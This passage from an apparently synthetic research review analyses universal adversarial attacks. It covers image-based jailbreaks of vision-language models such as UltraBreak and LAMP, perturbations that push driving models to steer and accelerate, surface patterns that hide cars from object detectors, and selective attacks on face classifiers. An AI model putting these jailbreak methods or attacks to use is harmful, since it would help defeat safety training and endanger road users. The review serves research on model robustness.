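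The restricted images contain shapes that resemble letters, and Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because most VLMs learn to read text in pictures. If so, mismatched connectors matter less for such patterns, just as two models with different connectors can still recognise the same cat. Results from an existing attack that writes part of the request into the picture are consistent with this. It averaged 66.5 per cent on the five other open models with a second set of requests, SafeBench, compared with 71.1 per cent for UltraBreak and 40.6 per cent with no attack. But it needs a new picture for every request, so it is not universal.

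Cui and colleagues' choice of judge is a weak point. They used a classifier from HarmBench, a public set of safety tests, to decide whether an answer was harmful, but Schaeffer and colleagues had dropped a HarmBench classifier because it often disagreed with their own judgement. However, Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench answers with StrongREJECT, which measures how specific and convincing an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. The evidence of transfer therefore does not depend on one judge, though many of GLM-4.1V's answers were evidently not very useful.

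Transfer to commercial models was weaker. Cui and colleagues used a milder set of requests for these and left out the most harmful ones:

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The image and instruction together added 10 to 14 points on the first three models, which are small or older. On GPT-5 the gain was two points, or one request if the set contained 50, as the round percentages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without it.

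Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on the two strongest models to size. Among open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and got worse with a larger target, and they expect attacks built on a larger surrogate to work on larger targets. The commercial models also differ from the surrogate in their safety training and in how they process images, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The 2024 conclusion still holds for the most capable systems in these tests.

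### LAMP and the easier goal of a wrong answer

The other recent claim comes from *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026), which tries to make a model answer ordinary questions about pictures wrongly, rather than answer harmful requests. LAMP adds faint perturbations to some of the images in a question, changing each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255. It trains these perturbations to disrupt how the model combines information from all the images.

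"Universal" here has its original meaning from image classifiers, since the same perturbations have to work on many different images and questions, wherever the altered images appear in the sequence. The assumed attacker posts pictures online and cannot know which other pictures a model will process with them. "Transferable" here means that the perturbations work on other models and other tasks.

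They computed two perturbations on one model, Mantis-CLIP, and tested them on that model and six others with five sets of questions. The average success rate was 75.8 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the best earlier attack in each case. LAMP was no weaker on other models than on its own source:

| Model | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (source) | 51.5% | 71.9% |
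| Mantis-SIGLIP | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 49.2% | 72.4% |
| VILA-1.5 | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 62.5% | 79.4% |

In the 2024 experiments, images transferred only to models closely related to the source model. LAMP's success rates are instead lowest on the source and its two relatives and highest on unrelated models. The order is nearly the same for the earlier attacks, so it probably reflects how easily each target model's answers stray from these questions rather than how well LAMP transfers to that model.

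LAMP's goal also makes high success rates easier to reach, because any wrong answer counts. A model that guesses at random among four options is wrong 75 per cent of the time, so LAMP only has to stop a model from using the pictures properly. A jailbreak image has to produce one particular kind of behaviour, which leaves far fewer ways to succeed. LAMP's results therefore do not contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, even though both papers describe their attacks as universal and test them on other models.

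Ishmam and colleagues compared LAMP with the 2024 method, which they adapted to their own task. On one set of questions, the 2024 method succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time on Mantis-CLIP, but only 15.6 per cent on VILA-1.5 and 13.6 per cent on MiniGPT-4, an early VLM. LAMP stayed between 69 and 71 per cent on all three. The comparison disadvantages the older method, which was designed for a different goal and for images without a size limit. Still, its sharp drop outside the source model matches its designers' own results, and LAMP's steady rates show that not every image attack transfers poorly between VLMs.

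## Attacking several outputs at once: driving models and selected classifiers

An attacker can have several goals even with one image and one model, if the model gives several outputs. An end-to-end driving model, for example, turns a camera image directly into a steering angle and an acceleration. How easily one perturbation can disturb both depends partly on how much the two outputs rely on the same image features. Shared features can help an attacker who wants every output to be wrong, but they hinder one who wants some outputs to be wrong and others to stay correct.

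### One perturbation for steering and speed

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *UniAda*, computed a single perturbation for all the frames of a driving video. (This is a third group with a first author named Zhang.) The attacker picks a direction for each output, such as steering right or accelerating. If $m_i(x)$ is the model's prediction for output $i$, and $d_i$ is $+1$ to raise it or $-1$ to lower it, the loss on frame $x_n$ is

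$$L_i(x_n, v) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\Big(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big(m_i(x_n+v)-m_i(x_n)\big)\Big)$$

This loss falls as the prediction moves in the chosen direction, and $\beta$ sets how sharply. The attack minimises the weighted total over all frames and both outputs:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{i\in\{S,A\}} a_i\,L_i(x_n, v)$$

where $S$ stands for steering and $A$ for acceleration. All frames count equally, and only the output weights $a_S$ and $a_A$, which add up to 1, change during the search.

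The rule for changing them comes from GradNorm, a method for training one network on several tasks. At each step, UniAda divides each output's current loss by its starting loss. It then divides the result by the average for the two outputs to get $q_i$, which is above 1 for an output that is lagging behind. The rule tries to reduce the gap

$$f_i = \big|\,N_i - \bar N\,q_i^{\gamma}\,\big|$$

where $N_i$ is the average length of the weighted gradient $a_i\nabla L_i$, $\bar N$ is the mean of the two lengths, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rule reacts.

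Suppose the acceleration loss has fallen to 45 per cent of its starting value and the steering loss to 55 per cent. Then $q$ is 0.9 for acceleration and 1.1 for steering. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, so the target length for steering is $1.1^{10}$, or 2.6 times the average, and the target for acceleration is about a third of the average. A small lag therefore leads to a large shift in the intended influence of each loss, although the weights move towards it in small steps.

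Unlike min-max weighting and MGDA, this rule uses both the losses and the gradients. It can correct gradient dominance, but it has no direct way to resolve a conflict because it ignores the angle between the gradients.

In a simulated video in which the car stops behind a black car, the acceleration error rose quickly at first while the steering error hardly changed. As the rule moved weight to steering, the steering error rose and the acceleration error levelled off. The weights settled after about 600 steps, mostly on steering, but the acceleration error then rose further. The two outputs probably share some features that the perturbation had begun to exploit.

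### Deviations on fourteen videos

The experiments covered three driving models. CILR and CILRS, a version of CILR that also predicts speed, learned from driving in the CARLA simulator. MotionTransformer learned from real driving. It takes the camera image and an estimate of motion between frames as input, and the attack changed only the image. The experiments used seven simulated videos for the first two models and seven recordings of real streets for MotionTransformer. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 out of 255 in the simulated videos and 5 out of 255 in the real ones. It always aimed to make the car steer right and accelerate.

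Two of the five baselines, DeepManeuver and DeepBillboard, attack only steering, and each uses one perturbation for the whole video. Perturbation Attack and the one-step FGSM compute a separate perturbation for each frame. The fifth, UniEqual, is UniAda with both weights fixed at one half. The table gives the mean deviation in the intended direction, in degrees for steering and km/h for speed.

| Attack | CILRS, steering | CILRS, speed | CILR, steering | CILR, speed | MotionTransformer, steering | MotionTransformer, speed |
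|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2 | 22.3 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 3.54 | 11.0 |
| UniEqual | 22.2 | 21.9 | 22.6 | 17.4 | 3.08 | 1.1 |
| DeepManeuver | 22.6 | – | 17.0 | – | 0.61 | – |
| DeepBillboard | 20.1 | – | 15.9 | – | 1.13 | – |
| Perturbation Attack | 16.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 2.69 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | 1.0 | 10.8 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 1.10 | −0.4 |

UniAda has the highest average in every column, but the baselines could have been stronger. Perturbation Attack can use a different perturbation for each frame, so it could match UniAda by using UniAda's perturbation on every frame. Its lower scores must come from a less thorough search. The comparison with UniEqual is fairer because only the weights differ.

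Adaptive weights worked better than equal ones. They gave a significantly larger deviation in 30 of 42 comparisons, one for each output of each model on each video. Equal weights gave a larger deviation in only five, by at most 1 km/h or 0.2 degrees, and never significantly. On CILRS, adaptive weights mainly improved the attack on steering, and the gain in average speed deviation was not significant. On MotionTransformer, they mainly improved the attack on speed. With equal weights, MotionTransformer slowed down instead of accelerating in three of the seven videos.

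Zhang and colleagues did not test any other fixed weights. In the black-car video, weights fixed from the start at the values they eventually settled at might have worked as well, but the attacker would have had to find those values first, and they would probably differ between models.

Strengthening the attack on one output barely weakened it on the other. In one CILRS video, adaptive weights raised the steering deviation from 11.2 to 25.9 degrees and lowered the speed deviation from 22.0 to 21.0 km/h. Attacking both outputs also worked better than attacking either alone. On CILRS, the joint attack produced a steering deviation of 29.2 degrees, compared with 23.7 for an attack on steering alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives complement each other. But an attacker interested only in steering could also use the joint perturbation, so the steering-only search had missed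 a better solution. The second objective evidently helped the search, but this does not prove that the goals would still agree at the best possible perturbation.

The result may also depend on the chosen directions. Changing the steering goal from right to left reverses that goal's gradient at the start of the search, so if steering right and going faster are compatible on a given frame, steering left and going faster must conflict there, at least for small changes. The experiments tested only the combination of right and faster.

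### Recorded frames and a moving car

UniAda's perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense. Each applies to the 15 to 66 frames of one video, and the deviations were measured on the same frames used to find it, so they do not show transfer to new scenes. Even on those frames, the perturbation for MotionTransformer moved the steering by more than 3.5 degrees only a third of the time, compared with 96.3 per cent on CILRS. Transfer between models was also weak, even from CILRS to the closely related CILR.

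The deviations also varied widely around the averages. On CILRS, the speed deviation was above 32.2 km/h on about half the frames and at most 4.6 km/h on a quarter. These figures are converted from the model's acceleration output and are not changes in the speed of any car.

A wrong steering command does not change the next frame of a recording, but in a moving car it would change the camera's view. The perturbation would then be applied to frames it was not computed for, and the error might grow or the model might correct it. In six of the seven simulated videos, the car stops for a pedestrian, another vehicle or a red light. An unwanted acceleration there could be serious, but the test cannot show whether a collision would follow. The attacker also needs the model's parameters and a way to alter the camera's images digitally.

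A closed-loop test, in which the model's commands determine its next input, would answer part of this. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues ran such tests on driving agents in the CARLA simulator, with attacks that blur or distort the camera image or add ghost objects to it. A simulator still omits much of what happens on a road, including the other sensors and the brakes that a real car might use to limit the harm.

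### One surface pattern for several models and tasks

An attacker who cannot alter the camera's images may try to alter the object in front of it. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind LADDER) studied surface patterns that make object detectors miss a car. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each box a confidence score, unlike the detectors discussed earlier, which look for adversarial images.

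The JMOF framework combines three objectives. The detection loss lowers the confidence of any box that overlaps the car, and the feature loss weakens and flattens the networks' internal response to it. The smoothness loss discourages abrupt changes of colour, which a camera may not capture from a distance. The search applies these objectives to four object detectors of different designs at once.

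According to Liu and colleagues, when the models' gradients are simply added, they can conflict, and large gradients can outweigh those of models that are harder to fool. They argue that a surface pattern makes both problems worse because it has fewer adjustable values than a whole image. Conflicts can also be local, as when two models' gradients oppose each other on the car's door but agree on its roof. Methods that discard the conflicting parts lose information the attack needs.

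Their remedy treats each small region of the surface separately. It replaces the models' gradients with perpendicular vectors of equal length, then gives more weight to the models that are harder to fool. For the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ from the worked example, the replacements point along $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$. Their sum points along $(1,2)$, which improves both objectives. Unlike MGDA, the method does not guarantee a step that avoids harming either objective. If one gradient is much longer than the other and nearly opposite to it, the step can still harm the objective with the shorter gradient unless that objective has enough weight.

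Liu and colleagues removed each loss in turn and measured the attack success rate, the share of images in which the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50 per cent. The images came from simulated locations that the search had not used.

| Objectives | Models used in the search | Other convolutional models | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without detection loss | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
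| Without feature loss | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without smoothness loss | 63.7% | 67.9% | 66.5% |

The detection loss matters most, but every term contributes. Liu and colleagues say the feature loss is meant to improve transfer, because different models respond to similar features. But removing it weakened the attack on the search models by 19 points, more than on the other two groups, so it seems to help the attack in general.

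The smoothness loss made this attack stronger, although similar requirements for a natural appearance weakened other attacks. It can help the attack work on new images, taken from different distances and angles, by steering the search away from fine detail that works only in particular views.

Success was higher on unseen models than on those used in the search, probably because the search included some of the hardest models to fool. Liu and colleagues chose models whose gradients had little in common. Transfer was much poorer with two similar detectors than with two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth model to four barely improved it. They also attribute the conflicts between objectives to dissimilar gradients, so an attacker who chooses more varied models to improve transfer makes the joint optimisation harder.

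They then paired an object detector with a model for either segmentation, which labels every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to, or depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance. In the table, lower detection and segmentation scores and higher depth errors mean a stronger attack. All the scores are for models used in the attack, except the first attack's segmentation and depth scores, since that attack used neither of those models.

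| Models attacked | Combination of gradients | Detection precision | Segmentation overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.8 | 83.8 | – |
| Two object detectors | JMOF | 41.5 | 71.4 | 7.9 |
| Detection and segmentation | Plain sum | 57.1 | 59.4 | – |
| Detection and segmentation | JMOF | 46.6 | 37.9 | – |
| Detection and depth | Plain sum | 64.5 | – | 20.4 |
| Detection and depth | JMOF | 46.1 | – | 56.7 |

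Replacing one object detector with a model for another task made JMOF about five points less effective on detection and greatly increased the damage to the other task. The plain sum did worse than JMOF on both tasks in each pair. These results suggest that dominance by one objective was not the only problem, because the attack should then have done well on that objective's task at the other's expense. They do not establish that the objectives conflict, because JMOF changes the directions, lengths and weights of the gradients together. Part of JMOF's strength came from treating small regions separately. When it treated the whole surface as one region, its success on the search models fell from 76.8 to 62.9 per cent.

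In a physical test with a small-scale model car, success rates were between 65.7 and 72.8 per cent, about ten points lower than in simulation. The effect can therefore survive real cameras and lighting, but a detector's failure to recognise a model car does not establish how a full-sized vehicle would respond in traffic. The method also needs a lot of memory and time because every step runs several large models.

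### When some classifiers must stay correct

UniAda and JMOF are designed to make every output fail. Some attackers want only certain outputs to fail, to avoid notice or to protect privacy. For example, someone might alter a profile photograph so that software gets their age wrong but still detects their glasses. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) separately measures the drop in accuracy on the target task and the drop on the other tasks, which should be small.

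Shared features make it easier to fool every task at once, but harder to fool some tasks while keeping others correct. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that the gradients of independent tasks partly cancel when an attacker adds them, so fooling every task gets harder as the number of tasks grows. The gradients of correlated tasks cancel less, so those tasks are easier to fool together. But to keep a task correct, the attacker has to lower its loss, which reverses its gradient. If the gradients of two tasks have a cosine of 0.9, protecting one task while attacking the other changes the cosine to -0.9, and the two objectives conflict strongly.

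The same angle determines how much of the attack gradient's length remains when a step avoids harming the protected task. If the cosine of the angle is $c$, an orthogonal step, like those used against detectors of adversarial images, keeps a share $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of that length. This share is 92 per cent at a cosine of 0.4, 44 per cent at 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99.

Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, tested selective attacks on photographs of faces, with a separate perturbation for each image. They trained separate classifiers for gender, age and glasses, each with two possible answers. If $J$ is the set of classifiers to attack and $K$ the set to protect, the attack is

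$$\max_v\ \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i\in J}L\big(f_i(x+v),\,y_i\big)+\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j\in K}L\big(f_j(x+v),\,1-y_j\big)$$

The first part pushes the attacked classifiers away from the correct labels. The second pushes the protected classifiers away from the wrong labels, and so towards the correct ones. The weights are fixed.

An ordinary attack on the gender classifier alone also made the age and glasses classifiers less accurate. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 4, gender accuracy fell from 93.8 to 3.7 per cent, age accuracy from 85.7 to 64.1, and glasses accuracy from 98.7 to 88.4. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, which permits a much larger change overall, age accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent and glasses accuracy to 50.5. The classifiers may share features, or the added noise may simply disturb all of them. A test with random noise of the same size could help distinguish these explanations.

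The table gives accuracy under the selective attack on 1,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Low accuracy for the attacked classifiers means the attack succeeded.

| Attacked | Protected | Accuracy on attacked, $\ell_2$ | Accuracy on protected, $\ell_2$ | Accuracy on attacked, $\ell_\infty$ | Accuracy on protected, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Glasses | 15.3% | 99.6% | 0% | 82.3% |
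| Glasses | Gender | 17.2% | 99.1% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Gender | Glasses, age | 17.3% | 99.3%, 91.7% | 0% | 72.3%, 98.8% |
| Glasses | Gender, age | 10.2% | 97.0%, 92.3% | 7.2% | 97.3%, 99.7% |
| Gender, glasses | Age | 47.3%, 28.0% | 97.3% | 10.9%, 38.5% | 100% |
| Gender, age | Glasses | 29.4%, 29.3% | 99.9% | 3.4%, 0.9% | 88.5% |

Protection worked, but it weakened the attack. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, when one classifier was protected, accuracy on the attacked one was 12 to 14 points higher than under an ordinary attack, both here and on a second collection of faces. Belavadi and colleagues describe this loss as insignificant, which understates it. The protection also covered only the classifiers named in the objective. When the attack targeted gender and protected glasses, age accuracy still fell to 69.6 per cent.

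Attacking two classifiers was harder than attacking one. Gender accuracy was 15.3 per cent when gender was the only target, but 47.3 per cent when the attack also targeted glasses and protected age. Belavadi and colleagues say that more targets weaken the protection, but in their tables the protected accuracy hardly changes and the attack becomes weaker. This may be because their formula averages the losses within each set, so two attacked classifiers each get half the weight of a single protected one. Other weights might have balanced the goals better, but the experiments did not vary them.

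Several protected classifiers became more accurate after the attack. Accuracy on age rose from 85.7 per cent to as much as 100, because the attack pushes the classifier towards the correct labels. The perturbation therefore changes the classifier's answers on images it had previously got wrong, rather than leaving it undisturbed, and an observer who knew its usual error rate might notice.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, set a goal closer to leaving the other outputs alone. (They are not the group behind MOS-Attack.) They attack a single network whose tasks share most of their layers, and require that no protected task's loss rise above its value on the unaltered image:

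$$\max_v\ L_t(x+v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i(x+v)\le L_i(x)\ \text{ for every } i\neq t$$

Here $t$ is the target task. They expect few perturbations to meet all the conditions, because the tasks share layers and a change that harms one task tends to harm the others.

Guo and colleagues solve the problem with a weighted sum of the task losses, using a positive weight for the target task and negative weights for the others. After each step, a protected task gets a stronger negative weight if its loss is above its original value and a weaker one if its loss is below it. With fixed weights, some of the attack's strength might go into making the protected tasks better than they need to be. They report that the method damaged the target task and preserved the others on two datasets of indoor and street scenes.

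They also claim that suitable weights are guaranteed to lead to an optimal solution of the original problem. That is too strong for neural networks because, as with a classifier and its detector, there may be no weights that give the best perturbation the best weighted score. Adjusting the weights during the search can still find a useful compromise. However, the method makes smaller adjustments each time a protected task meets its condition, so the weights may stop changing before the search reaches the best compromise.
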